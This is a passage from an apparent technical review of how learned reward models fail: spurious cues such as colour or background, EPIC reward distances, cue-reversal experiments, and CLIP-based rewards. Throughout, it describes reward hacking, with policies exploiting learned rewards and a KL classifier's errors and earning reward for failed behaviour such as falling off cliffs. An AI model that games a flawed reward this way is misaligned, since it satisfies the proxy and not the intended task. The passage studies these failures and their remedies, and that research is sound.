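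Hiding a causal variable from the reward model did even more damage. In Feeding, success fell from 0.973 to 0.040 when the reward model could not observe the food. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without observing the food, so the missing information was needed to judge the behaviour even though the robot could perform the task without it. The 0.973 success rate is much higher than the 0.603 in the main experiment, probably because this comparison used a larger reward network.

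To study label noise, the researchers simulated four kinds of imperfect annotator. One sampled its choices from the Bradley–Terry model, one gave less weight to the early part of a trajectory, one skipped pairs when both trajectories were poor, and one gave the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. The first kind mislabelled fewer than 3 per cent of pairs, but policies trained on the resulting rewards did far worse than those trained with perfect labels, even though the reward models' test accuracy was at least as high. Some reward models with a validation accuracy of 0.995 led to worse behaviour than others with 0.985.

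Larger networks did not reliably help. Only Feeding with the full dataset improved steadily as the network grew. Reacher improved at first and then fell below its starting point. Larger networks tended to do worse on the smallest datasets.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

Tien and colleagues also compared the learned and true rewards directly, using a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Two rewards can give different numbers and still favour the same policies. For example, one may be double the other, or may include potential shaping, a bonus for entering certain states that the agent loses again on leaving them. EPIC first removes the shaping by rewriting each reward $R$ as

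$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $s$, $a$ and $s'$ are a state, an action and the next state, $\gamma$ is the discount on future reward, and the capital letters are randomly drawn states and actions. EPIC then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewritten rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

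$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for rewards that agree perfectly, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

The spoon example shows that the distance between the same two rewards depends on which transitions go into the correlation. If a reward depends only on the state the agent reaches, the rewriting step subtracts a constant, so $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation between $d$ and $-|d|$. When the spoon is always in front of the face, the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0. When its positions are spread evenly in front and behind, the correlation is 0 and the distance is 0.71. When it is always behind the head, the distance is 1.

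The Feeding experiments produced such a reversal. On the trajectories used for reward learning, the reward fitted to noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one fitted to perfect labels (a distance of 0.136 versus 0.165), but on the trajectories from policy training it was further away (0.164 versus 0.130). The reversal was larger when comparing network sizes. The larger network was closer than the smaller one on the reward-learning data (0.210 versus 0.233) but further away on the policy-training data (0.707 versus 0.598). A distance of 0.707 means that its reward had essentially no correlation with the true reward on that data.

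Gleave and colleagues anticipated this problem. They proved that a small EPIC distance limits how much true reward a policy loses, but only if the coverage distribution includes every transition that the optimised policies make. They also built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward everywhere except near one rarely visited state, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on random behaviour and almost zero on expert behaviour, but 0.397 on a mixture of the two. A policy trained on Mirage performed very badly.

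Later work found further weaknesses in EPIC. Its formula includes impossible transitions, such as a robot teleporting across a room, for which a learned reward's values are arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore use a model of the environment to sample more realistic transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, argue that both this method and EPIC become unreliable when the data cover few of the possible transitions. *STARC* (2023) proves that EPIC does not bound the kind of loss that usually matters in practice. A more basic obstacle to auditing a real reward model is that comparing it with the true reward requires already having the true reward.

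Tien and colleagues' other measure does not need the true reward. They trained a classifier to distinguish the state–action pairs used for reward learning from those in the optimised policy's trajectories, and used its outputs to estimate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they separate. In Feeding, the divergence rose from 4.7 to 45.7 when the food was hidden and to 13.2 when the labels were noisy. In Reacher with the largest dataset, however, noisy labels lowered it slightly, from 7.4 to 6.7. A high value shows that the policy has moved beyond the data used to train its reward, where the reward's accuracy is unknown. It does not show that the policy behaves badly.

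### Trying to prevent the failures

Tien and colleagues tried four strengths of a penalty on the KL divergence, which might keep the policy closer to the training data if optimisation moves it into unfamiliar states. None helped. The classifier that estimated the divergence stayed fixed during policy training, and they think the policy learned to exploit its errors as well.

They also tried collecting new preferences as the policy changed. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten trajectories from the latest policy, labelled comparisons involving them, and trained the reward model and policy a little further. Test error stayed very low, but the policies still performed poorly.

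Collecting preferences during training can also produce a reward that works only for the policy trained alongside it. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by freezing the learned reward and training a new policy on it from scratch. In HalfCheetah, giving the original policy more training between rounds of preference collection improved that policy but made the new ones worse. The likely reason is that later comparisons were mostly of good trajectories, so the reward model learned little about how an untrained policy should improve.

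Choosing comparisons more carefully may work better. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) studied reward models trained on a fixed collection of trajectories, using six small grid-world tasks they built with planted cues. In some tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. When the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, the water is calm, so a reward model may learn to reward calm water, which the agent can get by standing still anywhere.

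Their method, IMPEC, keeps a list of trajectories sorted from best to worst. It picks the trajectory whose place in the list would most reduce uncertainty about the reward network's weights, and collects comparisons until it finds that place. It can then infer many other preferences without collecting more. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

In a task with lava to avoid, IMPEC's policies earned an average return of 17.7, against 8.7 for ordinary preference learning. In a version where the goal moved at test time, the averages were 7.2 and 3.5. All the methods did badly on a task that involved finding a particular door. The evidence is fairly weak, since each average comes from five runs and only the moving-goal result has a p-value below 0.05. In a separate test with 25 runs per method, 2 of IMPEC's runs failed, compared with 6 for ordinary preference learning. Ordinary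 preference learning matched IMPEC's consistency only with 1,500 comparisons, five times the 300 that IMPEC used (150 initial pairs and 150 comparisons for sorting). Chen and colleagues describe this as ten times the data, which counts only the initial pairs.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a method that targets the ambiguity more directly. The robot first identifies which features a person's demonstrations left unclear, such as how far to keep a cup of coffee from people. It then asks the person to compare trajectories that differ in those features. In simulation, after five questions, choices based on the resulting rewards scored 13 per cent better on average than choices based on rewards learned with standard question selection.

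*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) studies corrections in which a person changes the scene instead of the robot's movement. Pulling a robot arm away from a laptop with a cup beside it also pulls the arm away from the cup, and none of the tested models learned from such corrections that only the laptop mattered. When the researchers moved the laptop and kept the robot's path fixed, one of the models learned the right feature. The edit separates the laptop from the cup, much as comparing a large blue box with a small red one can separate size from color.

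### What hand-built inputs leave open

The reward models of Tien and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues take short lists of engineer-chosen variables as input, so the researchers could delete a suspect variable and retrain the model. This makes the experiments good evidence that even tens of thousands of error-free preference labels can fit both a reward that works and one that fails when a policy optimises it.

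The experiments provide much less evidence about embeddings. A pretrained image encoder might represent colour strongly and distance weakly, and an engineer could not remove colour by deleting a single input. Rewards computed from camera images can fail in similar ways. *CriticHack* (2026) examines a visual reward that gave robots credit for moving objects the instruction did not mention. Putting those objects back in their original places before scoring the images raised success on one stacking task from 19 to 82 per cent. But finding out whether a learned embedding leads a reward model to follow a cue like colour requires tests on the embedding itself, such as the colour swaps that Hwang and colleagues use.

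## Experiments that reverse a misleading cue in learned embeddings

In a cue-reversal experiment, a cue such as the colour of an object accompanies the preferred behaviour throughout training and the rejected behaviour at test. The preferences stay the same, so a reward model that relies on the causal feature should keep its accuracy, while one that relies on the cue should start to rank pairs the wrong way round.

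### Reading the accuracy after a reversal

An early example from image classification is Colored MNIST, introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). In this two-class task, handwritten digits are red or green, and the colour strongly predicts the class. According to *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), a network with standard training classified 87.4 per cent of images correctly with the training colours and 17.1 per cent with the colours reversed. The best possible classifier that ignored colour would score 75 per cent on both. Random guessing would score about 50 per cent, so the network's 17.1 per cent means that it was classifying mainly by colour.

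The same reasoning applies to preference pairs, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. A reward model whose accuracy is well below 0.5 after the reversal is following the cue. An accuracy near 0.5 means that the rewards no longer indicate which item people prefer, which can happen in more than one way. Suppose again that a reward gives $a$ points for size and $b$ for colour, so that the preferred item leads by $a - b$ once the colours are swapped. If $a$ and $b$ are both close to zero, the model has learned neither feature. If they are large but about equal, they cancel, and incidental differences such as the objects' positions decide each comparison. High accuracy does not show that the model ignores colour, because it requires only that $a$ exceed $b$.

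Testing without the cue helps separate these cases. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, did this with a model that rates image quality. The model writes its rating as text instead of computing it from an embedding, but the same design would work for a reward model. They added a neutral sentence to each prompt. For about 90 per cent of the training images, the sentence appeared eight times if people had rated the image highly and once if they had rated it poorly. They also trained a control model on the same images, with the two versions of the text assigned at random.

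The trained model's ratings had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.891 when the cue matched its training, 0.594 when the cue was reversed and 0.827 when there was no cue. The control model scored between 0.822 and 0.825 throughout. The first model had therefore learned to judge images as well as the control and had also learned to use the length of the text. Li and colleagues measure this reliance by comparing the two models' gap in the matched and reversed conditions:

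$$I = (0.891 - 0.822) - (0.594 - 0.825) = 0.300$$

$I$ was 0.892 with a cue that stated a preliminary rating of 4.50 or 1.50. Without that cue, the model scored 0.760 and its control scored 0.820, so the shortcut had also kept the model from learning as much as it could have about the images. The original model already relied on this cue to some extent before the training, since its correlation was −0.315 when the hints were reversed.

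### Red cubes and blue cubes

Hwang and colleagues reversed a color cue in embedding-based reward models for a simulated robot arm. Each scene contains a large cube and a small one, and the robot should pick up, push, place or pull the larger one. During training, the larger cube is always red in the Pick and Pull tasks and always blue in Push and Place. Every preference pair compares a trajectory that handles the larger cube with one that handles the smaller cube.

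They trained some models on state variables, including each cube's colour, size and position, and others on camera images. In both cases, the reward is the inner product of the trajectory embedding and the task embedding. On Pick, a plain Bradley–Terry model trained on state variables ranked 98.0% of pairs correctly before the colours were swapped and 54.0% afterwards. The accuracy of the same type of model trained on images fell from 83.3% to 16.7%.

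The two results suggest different faults. With an accuracy of 0.540, the first model had almost no usable preference signal left. Without a test on cubes of the same colour, it is unclear whether it had failed to learn size or had given size and colour similar weight. The second model evidently followed colour. If a model uses colour alone, swapping the colours reverses every judgement, so an accuracy of 0.833 becomes exactly 0.167.

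A perfect correlation did not always lead to such a large drop. Plain models that used state variables still scored 0.987 on Push, 0.867 on Pull and 0.830 on Place after the swap, while those that used images scored 0.610, 0.053 and 0.460. Size may be harder to extract from pixels, where it varies with distance, than from a list that gives it as a number. This would fit the finding of Cruz and colleagues that models favour features they can extract easily. However, the image experiments also used half as many pairs and much longer trajectory segments. In an earlier version of the work, *Causally Robust Preference Learning with Reasons*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues add that the two trajectories in an image pair followed the same sequence of actions and differed in little besides the choice of cube and its starting position. The images therefore offered few clues other than size and colour.

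Another experiment used background colour as the misleading cue in Meta-World, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. For Push, the preferred trajectories had a blue background and the rejected ones a grey background. For Push-Wall, in which the robot must push a puck around a wall, the colours were the other way round. The rejected trajectories came from a controller with ten times as much random noise, so the behaviour also differed considerably. Yet after the backgrounds were swapped, the plain Bradley–Terry models scored only 0.233 on Push and 0.113 on Push-Wall.

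### Adding the reason for a preference

Hwang and colleagues' remedy is to attach a short reason to each preference, such as "the cube is larger". Their method, ReCouPLe, uses the frozen language encoder to turn this sentence into a vector $\psi$. It then splits the trajectory embedding $\phi$ into a part along $\psi$ and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

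Taking the inner product of each part with the task embedding $v$ splits the reward into $r_{\parallel} = \phi_{\parallel} \cdot v$ and $r_{\perp} = \phi_{\perp} \cdot v$, which add up to the ordinary reward. For a pair in which trajectory $A$ is preferred to trajectory $B$, the main training losses are

$$L_{\text{reason}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_{\parallel}(A) - r_{\parallel}(B)\big), \qquad L_{\text{eq}} = \big(r_{\perp}(A) - r_{\perp}(B)\big)^2$$

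The reason loss applies the Bradley–Terry loss only to the part of the reward along $\psi$, so that part has to explain the preference. The equality loss keeps the rest of the reward neutral by penalising any difference in it between the two trajectories.

For example, let $\psi = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0.8, 0.6)$, and suppose the preferred and rejected trajectories have embeddings (2, 3) and (1, 1). Their ordinary rewards are 3.4 and 1.4. The direction of the reason contributes only 0.8 of the 2.0 difference, and something else, perhaps colour, contributes the other 1.2. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss does not penalise this. The equality loss adds a penalty of 1.44, which training can remove by making the second coordinate equal for both trajectories.

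A further term limits $r_{\parallel}$'s share of the total reward. This prevents the model from discarding the orthogonal part, which can still hold information about the task that does not distinguish the two trajectories. After training, the model computes the full reward $\phi \cdot v$ without taking a reason as input.

Hwang and colleagues also tested an inequality version, which replaces $L_{\text{eq}}$ with a softer requirement that the reason explain more of the preference than the orthogonal part does:

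$$L_{\text{ineq}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta r_{\parallel} - \Delta r_{\perp}) - \log \sigma(\Delta r_{\parallel} + \Delta r_{\perp})$$

Here $\Delta$ is the preferred trajectory's value minus the rejected one's. The table shows accuracy after the cue was reversed, averaged over three runs for the cube tasks. The models in the last three columns were trained on two tasks together.

| Task and input | Bradley–Terry, one task | Bradley–Terry, two tasks | ReCouPLe, equality | ReCouPLe, inequality |
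|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick, state variables | 0.540 | 0.600 | 0.820 | 0.633 |
| Place, state variables | 0.830 | 0.820 | 0.940 | 0.807 |
| Pick, images | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.707 | 0.433 |
| Push, images | 0.610 | 0.673 | 0.987 | 0.927 |
| Push, swapped background | 0.233 | 0.367 | 0.713 | 0.793 |
| Push-Wall, swapped background | 0.113 | 0.227 | 0.760 | 0.900 |

The equality version worked better on the cubes, where the stated reason was almost the only difference between the trajectories in a pair. The inequality version worked better on the swapped backgrounds, where the reasons varied from pair to pair and the trajectories also differed in other legitimate ways.

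### The help from a second task

The reason alone does not determine which feature the trajectory encoder represents along $\psi$. An encoder trained only on Pick could represent redness along $\psi$ and satisfy both losses, because the larger cube in Pick is always red. In Place, the reason is the same but the larger cube is blue. An encoder that represents redness along $\psi$ would then favour the wrong cube, whereas one that represents size along $\psi$ would favour the right cube in both tasks.

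Using two tasks does less to discourage the colour shortcut in an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, because each task has its own embedding $v$ and the encoder can make red cubes score highly along one embedding and blue cubes along the other. ReCouPLe's shared reason makes the shortcut more complicated but does not rule it out, since an encoder could in principle identify the task from the scene and use $\psi$ to represent redness in Pick and blueness in Place.

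All of ReCouPLe's cue-reversal results come from training on tasks with opposite colours, so the fair comparison is with the Bradley–Terry model trained on the same tasks. When trained on all four cube tasks, that model improves considerably without any reasons. Its average accuracy on swapped images is 0.705, against 0.985 for the equality version of ReCouPLe. With state variables, the averages are 0.864 and 0.878, a difference too small to mean much with three runs. On Pull, ReCouPLe does slightly worse, at 0.860 against 0.907. Reasons therefore clearly help with images, but with state variables most of the improvement comes from training on a greater variety of tasks.

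In the two-task experiment with state variables, removing the consistency loss, which controls the orthogonal part, lowered average accuracy after the swap from 0.872 to 0.726. The two-task Bradley–Terry model averaged 0.710, so making the reason explain the preference helped little unless the rest of the reward also stayed neutral. When the limit on the share of $r_{\parallel}$ was removed as well, accuracy was 0.727. Hwang and colleagues credit both terms, but they removed the limit only together with the consistency loss, so its separate contribution is unknown.

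With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, the equality version of ReCouPLe still scored 0.783 on Pick and 0.940 on Place. It also improved more with additional preferences than the two-task Bradley–Terry model did. As the number of pairs per task rose from 200 to 2,000, its accuracy on Pick rose from 0.733 to 0.913, while the Bradley–Terry model's rose from 0.573 to 0.693. This fits a theoretical result in *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) that reliance on a spurious feature can persist even with unlimited data from the same distribution.

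### Whether a sentence isolates a feature

The method assumes that the text embedding of a reason gives a direction that separates the causal feature from everything else. This is doubtful for language encoders in general. "The cube is larger" and "the cube is red" share most of their words and grammar, so their embeddings may point in similar directions. If they do, projecting onto one would keep much of the component along the other.

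In the cube experiments, the trajectory encoder could adapt to this because what it represented along $\psi$ was not fixed, and the opposite colours made it less likely to represent redness there. The sentence may therefore have served mainly as a label for pairs with the same explanation. Replacing its embedding with a fixed random vector would test this. If accuracy did not fall, the meaning of the words would matter little. The ablations remove loss terms but keep the sentence embeddings, so they do not settle the question.

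Hwang and colleagues replaced the single reason with 16 paraphrases per task, including "red cube is larger" and "smaller cube is not picked". The equality version's accuracy rose slightly, to 0.867 on Pick and 0.967 on Place. The method thus works with different phrasings of a correct reason, even with an irrelevant mention of colour, but the test included no wrong reasons.

The reasons were all synthetic, and every cube pair came with the correct one. In Meta-World, a program drew each reason from the components of the true reward, favouring those on which the preferred trajectory had the largest advantage. People may find it harder to say why they prefer something, or may give a reason that played no part in their choice. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or expensive to collect, and that they tested the method only in simulation.

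Their policy results are encouraging but limited. They labelled recorded trajectories with the learned rewards and trained policies on this fixed dataset by offline reinforcement learning. In the colour-swapped scenes, policies trained with ReCouPLe's rewards succeeded more often than policies trained with the Bradley–Terry model's rewards. In a separate Meta-World experiment on transfer to a new task, reward accuracy under the shift correlated with policy success (0.924). Tien and colleagues found a much weaker link between test accuracy and behaviour, but their test pairs resembled the training data, and their policies could explore states that the data did not cover.

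Cue-reversal experiments that train with a perfectly reliable cue may also overstate how much models rely on less reliable ones. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained language-model agents while varying how often a cue in the prompt coincided with the need for a search tool. The agents clearly learned the shortcut when the cue was reliable in at least 80 per cent of cases, but the effect largely disappeared at 70 per cent and below. Whether reward models have a similar threshold is unknown.

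### Finding the odd one out

Wu and Choudhury (2025) built a comparable test for language in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*. Each question lists five foods, four from one category and one from another, and the reward model should give the highest score to the odd one out. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.2. If the majority in every training question is fruit, the rule "choose whatever is not a fruit" works as well in training as the intended rule. The test questions have a different majority, such as vegetables.

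This test mostly makes the cue useless instead of reversing it. When most items are vegetables, the odd item is a fruit in about a quarter of questions, and the shortcut always rejects the right answer. The other questions contain no fruit, so the shortcut can only guess among the five items. Its expected accuracy is 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15, close to the chance level of 0.2. A low score alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a model uses the shortcut or has learned nothing that transfers.

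Wu and Choudhury compared an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model with their own method, DIAL, which also trains on unlabelled questions from the test category. DIAL adds a second network, called a critic, that looks for differences between the embeddings of the labelled and unlabelled data. The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to match the other:

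$$W = \sup_{\lVert f \rVert_L \le 1} \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled}}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unlabelled}}[f]$$

The condition under the supremum limits how quickly the critic's output $f$ can change with its input. Training adjusts the language model to reduce this distance while a linear head learns the preferences from the labelled data. The aim is an embedding that represents "the item that does not fit" the same way in every category.

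Across all 20 combinations of training and test category, the ordinary model averaged 0.318 and DIAL averaged 0.559, and DIAL scored higher in every combination. Wu and Choudhury attribute the ordinary model's poor results to the shortcut, but its scores ranged widely, from 0.091 when trained on fruit and tested on snacks to 0.708 when trained on vegetables and tested on fruit. In some cases, then, it had learned much more than which category to avoid. The categories also overlap (cookies are listed as both a dessert and a snack), so some questions may have no clear answer.

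DIAL's advantage depends on having examples from the new category during training, whereas ReCouPLe was trained without the swapped colours. Matching the embeddings can also preserve a shortcut. Wu and Choudhury describe a case in which the odd item is always a vegetable among fruits in the labelled data and always a fruit among vegetables in the unlabelled data. The model could match the two sets by giving fruits in one the same embeddings as vegetables in the other, and still have learned only the rule "not fruit". They suggest using more varied unlabelled data, so that no fixed pairing of categories would work.

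## Rewards computed from image and text embeddings

A reward computed with CLIP needs no preference pairs, so any misleading correlations, such as with colour, come from the captioned pictures CLIP was trained on. An engineer who types in a goal sentence cannot see these correlations.

### From a goal sentence to a trained policy

In 2023, Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to hold eight poses. The reward was the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of a goal sentence and an image of the current state. For each pose, one of the researchers watched 100 trajectories and counted a success if the robot held the pose at least half the time. The robot succeeded every time on five poses, including kneeling and the splits. It succeeded 64 per cent of the time at putting its hands on its hips, and never at crossing its arms or standing on one leg. The researchers suspect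 that CLIP could not distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the robot's round feet might make it impossible to balance on one leg.

The robot learned to kneel only when its reward came from the largest public CLIP model of the time. With three smaller models, the success rate was zero, even though the EPIC distance between the reward and human labels shrank steadily as the models grew.

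The look of the scene also affected success. The robot knelt successfully in 36 per cent of trajectories with the simulator's original textures, 91 per cent with more realistic ones, and 100 per cent when the camera also had a better view. CLIP may represent poses poorly in pictures that look unlike its training photographs, so these results don't show that it treated texture as a sign of kneeling.

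### Projecting the image onto the goal

Rocamonde and colleagues also proposed goal-baseline regularisation, which is meant to remove irrelevant parts of the image embedding. The engineer writes a second sentence that describes the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot". Let $\mathbf{g}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ be the embeddings of the goal, the baseline and the image, each scaled to length 1, and let $L$ be the line through $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$. The reward is

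$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert \alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g} \big\rVert^2$$

The formula is easier to interpret after splitting the distance between image and goal into two parts. If $d_{\parallel}$ is the distance along the line and $d_{\perp}$ is the image's distance from the line, then

$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(d_{\parallel}^2 + (1-\alpha)^2 d_{\perp}^2\big)$$

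With $\alpha = 0$ this is the ordinary cosine similarity. With $\alpha = 1$ only the embedding's position along the line matters, so a new background has no effect if it shifts the embedding perpendicular to $\mathbf{g} - \mathbf{b}$. But the line also captures whatever else CLIP associates with the goal. If most photographs of kneeling people came from churches, for example, a church in the background could still move the embedding towards "kneeling".

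On the kneeling task, regularisation brought the reward closer to human labels at every model size, with the biggest gains for small models. Most intermediate values of $\alpha$ worked better than 0 or 1, perhaps because the full projection also discards some useful information. However, the policies that learned the five poses used $\alpha = 0$, so their success is not evidence for regularisation.

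*MARVL* (2026) uses a similar projection for robot manipulation. Along trajectories that solved the task, the raw CLIP reward often fell as the robot approached the goal, while the projected reward rose steadily. In another test, the raw reward fluctuated drastically when the camera angle switched at random every five steps, but the reward from a fine-tuned image encoder stayed consistent.

### Trajectories that fail the instruction

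A CLIP-type reward can also miss differences that matter. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe two such faults in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*. The first is state entanglement. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" may have similar embeddings because they share most of their words, even though the outcomes differ. The second is composition insensitivity, where the reward ignores whether the agent completed all the steps or did them in the right order. An agent told to turn off a machine and then repair it might earn almost full reward even if it did the repair first.

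Two reward models, Pixl2R and ELLM-, were tested in three environments: Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game; Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards; and a Minigrid task in which an agent must visit objects in a given order. In each, a written walkthrough split the task into instructions, and the agent earned extra reward when its behaviour matched the current instruction. Pixl2R embedded only the latest frame, while ELLM- used a stretch of the trajectory.

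Because the games look nothing like photographs, the researchers first fine-tuned CLIP on correctly matched trajectories and instructions, using about 80,000 pairs each for Crafter and Minigrid and 300 for Montezuma's Revenge. They then altered matching pairs so that the trajectory no longer fulfilled the instruction, for example by reversing the frames or changing "do" to "do not do". They also joined two trajectories and their two instructions, then swapped the order of either the trajectories or the instructions, or cut one part off.

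The altered pairs still received high similarity scores in all three environments, even though fine-tuning had included similar pairs as negative examples. During policy training, agents in Montezuma's Revenge earned reward across large areas of the map, including for falling off cliffs.

Ordinary validation did little to reveal the problem. On Crafter, 98 per cent of the pairs that the reward models accepted were true matches, yet agents trained with these rewards did much worse than agents trained without them. The reward models were not the only cause, because the fixed walkthrough also hindered agents. For example, it did not cover what to do when a zombie attacks.

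### Undeserved rewards and missing rewards

Huang and colleagues argue that false positives (rewards for behaviour that fails the instruction) do more harm than false negatives (missing rewards for behaviour that fulfils it). They treat the extra reward as an estimate $h(s)$ of how much reward the agent can still earn from state $s$. The true maximum is $V^*(s)$. A result from earlier work by Cheng and colleagues limits the loss caused by errors in this estimate:

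$$\text{bias} \le (1-\beta)\gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1} (\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t) - h(s_t)\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1} \gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t) - \tilde{V}^*(s_t)\big)\Big]\Big)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount on future reward, $1-\beta$ is the weight on the estimate, and $\tilde{V}^*$ is the highest value achievable when the extra reward is included. The first sum is computed under the best policy, $\pi^*$, and grows when the estimate is too low. The second is computed under the policy being trained, $\pi$, and grows when the estimate is too high.

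If the estimate is never too high, the second sum cannot be positive. If it is too high in some states, the policy may learn to visit those states and reach others nearby that are also overestimated, which can compound the error. This makes the asymmetry plausible but does not prove it for every task, because the argument compares upper limits on the loss. Missing rewards also do some harm because they increase the first sum.

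A controlled experiment in three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge gives more direct evidence. The researchers replaced CLIP with simulated rewards based on the game's internal state. Agents given a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, but no instruction reward, always reached the exit and scored 0.550 on a measure of how much reward they earned over training. Adding perfect instruction rewards to this bonus raised the score to 0.608. When agents also earned small rewards for merely coming near the right places, the score fell to 0.183 and the success rate to 73.3 per cent.

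Ignoring the order of instructions was worse still, with a score of 0.051 and a success rate of 16.7 per cent. Agents kept walking to the door, the last instruction, without first collecting the key that opens it. Having no instruction reward at all, the extreme case of false negatives, did far less damage. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are unusually hard and have very sparse rewards, which may exaggerate the harm from false positives. On other tasks, credit for partly correct behaviour might help an agent explore.

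### Paying once and paying less

Their remedy, BIMI (Binary Mutual Information), rewards the agent at most once per instruction, and only when the similarity $p(l \mid \tau)$ between instruction $l$ and trajectory $\tau$ reaches a threshold $\hat{q}$:

$$r = \max\big(\mathbf{1}\{p(l \mid \tau) \ge \hat{q}\} - p(l),\; 0\big)$$

The researchers set $\hat{q}$ so that about 90 per cent of true matches pass. The term $p(l)$ is the share of time steps at which the previous policy's trajectories passed the threshold. If the model accepted "climb the ladder" at 30 per cent of steps, the reward for that instruction falls from 1 to 0.7.

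The table shows scores based on how consistently agents completed the subtasks, and higher scores are better. The novelty bonus comes from a separate method called DEIR.

| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.40 |
| Pixl2R with BIMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| Pixl2R and novelty bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
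| Pixl2R with BIMI and novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

On average, BIMI improved scores by 67 per cent for Pixl2R and 22 per cent for ELLM-. Most of the gain came from Minigrid, where the original rewards were particularly harmful. BIMI lowered scores in Crafter because its $p(l)$ term reduces rewards for frequent successes, and survival there requires repeating actions such as drinking water. Combining BIMI with the novelty bonus was clearly better than the bonus alone only in Montezuma's Revenge. BIMI leaves the embedding unchanged, so a reversed trajectory that passes the threshold still earns the reward.

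### Insensitivity and spurious features

The altered pairs mostly reveal insensitivity to meaning. Reversing a trajectory changes whether it fulfils the instruction, so the reward should change but hardly does. Reliance on a spurious feature is a different failure, in which the reward changes when it should stay the same. For a linear reward with weights $w$, an edit that shifts the embedding by $\delta$ changes the reward by $w \cdot \delta$. This change is near zero for an edit that matters if the reward is insensitive, and far from zero for an irrelevant edit if the reward relies on a spurious feature.

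The two faults can occur together, but finding one does not prove that the other is present. A model that ignores word order may respond correctly to everything else. The rewards for falling off cliffs show that something in those frames raised the similarity, but they don't show which feature did so.

Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024), in *If CLIP Could Talk*, found more direct evidence of spurious features in CLIP-type embeddings. They trained a language model to describe flowers, birds, cars and other categories, and rewarded it when its text had a high cosine similarity to pictures of the category. Some of the descriptions it learned to write, such as "Click to enlarge photo of" followed by the category's name, contained no information about the category. For CLIP on a flower dataset, 45 per cent of descriptions were uninformative in this way, and 64 per cent of the rest mentioned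 only non-visual facts, such as where a plant grows.

The flower descriptions raised CLIP's classification accuracy to 73.7 per cent, from 63.3 per cent with a standard set of generic captions. Web-style phrases can therefore help CLIP match pictures to names, even though they do not describe anything in the picture. A reward model may thus rank the same states differently when given two goal sentences with the same meaning.

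### Using symmetries of the task

A newer method targets both faults. Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, adjust CLIP's image encoder using facts about the task that an engineer supplies. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, a mirror image should earn the same reward because leaning left is as bad as leaning right. An upside-down image should earn a different one. If $o^+$ denotes altered images that should keep their reward and $o^-$ images that should not, the loss is

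$$L = \beta\,\mathrm{std}\big(r(o), r(o_1^+), \dots\big) - (1-\beta)\,\mathrm{std}\big(r(o), r(o_1^-), \dots\big)$$

where std is the standard deviation and $\beta$ is 0.5. The first term penalises changes in reward that should not happen. The second encourages changes that should happen, which stops the encoder from giving every picture the same score. MountainCar, in which a car must climb a hill, has no such symmetry. There, the researchers use another loss that makes differences in reward proportional to the distance between states.

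Fine-tuning lowered the EPIC distance from the true reward in all four environments:

| Environment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.431 | 0.278 |
| MountainCar | 0.311 | 0.233 |
| Reach (robot arm) | 0.344 | 0.313 |
| ReposeCube (robot hand) | 0.296 | 0.261 |

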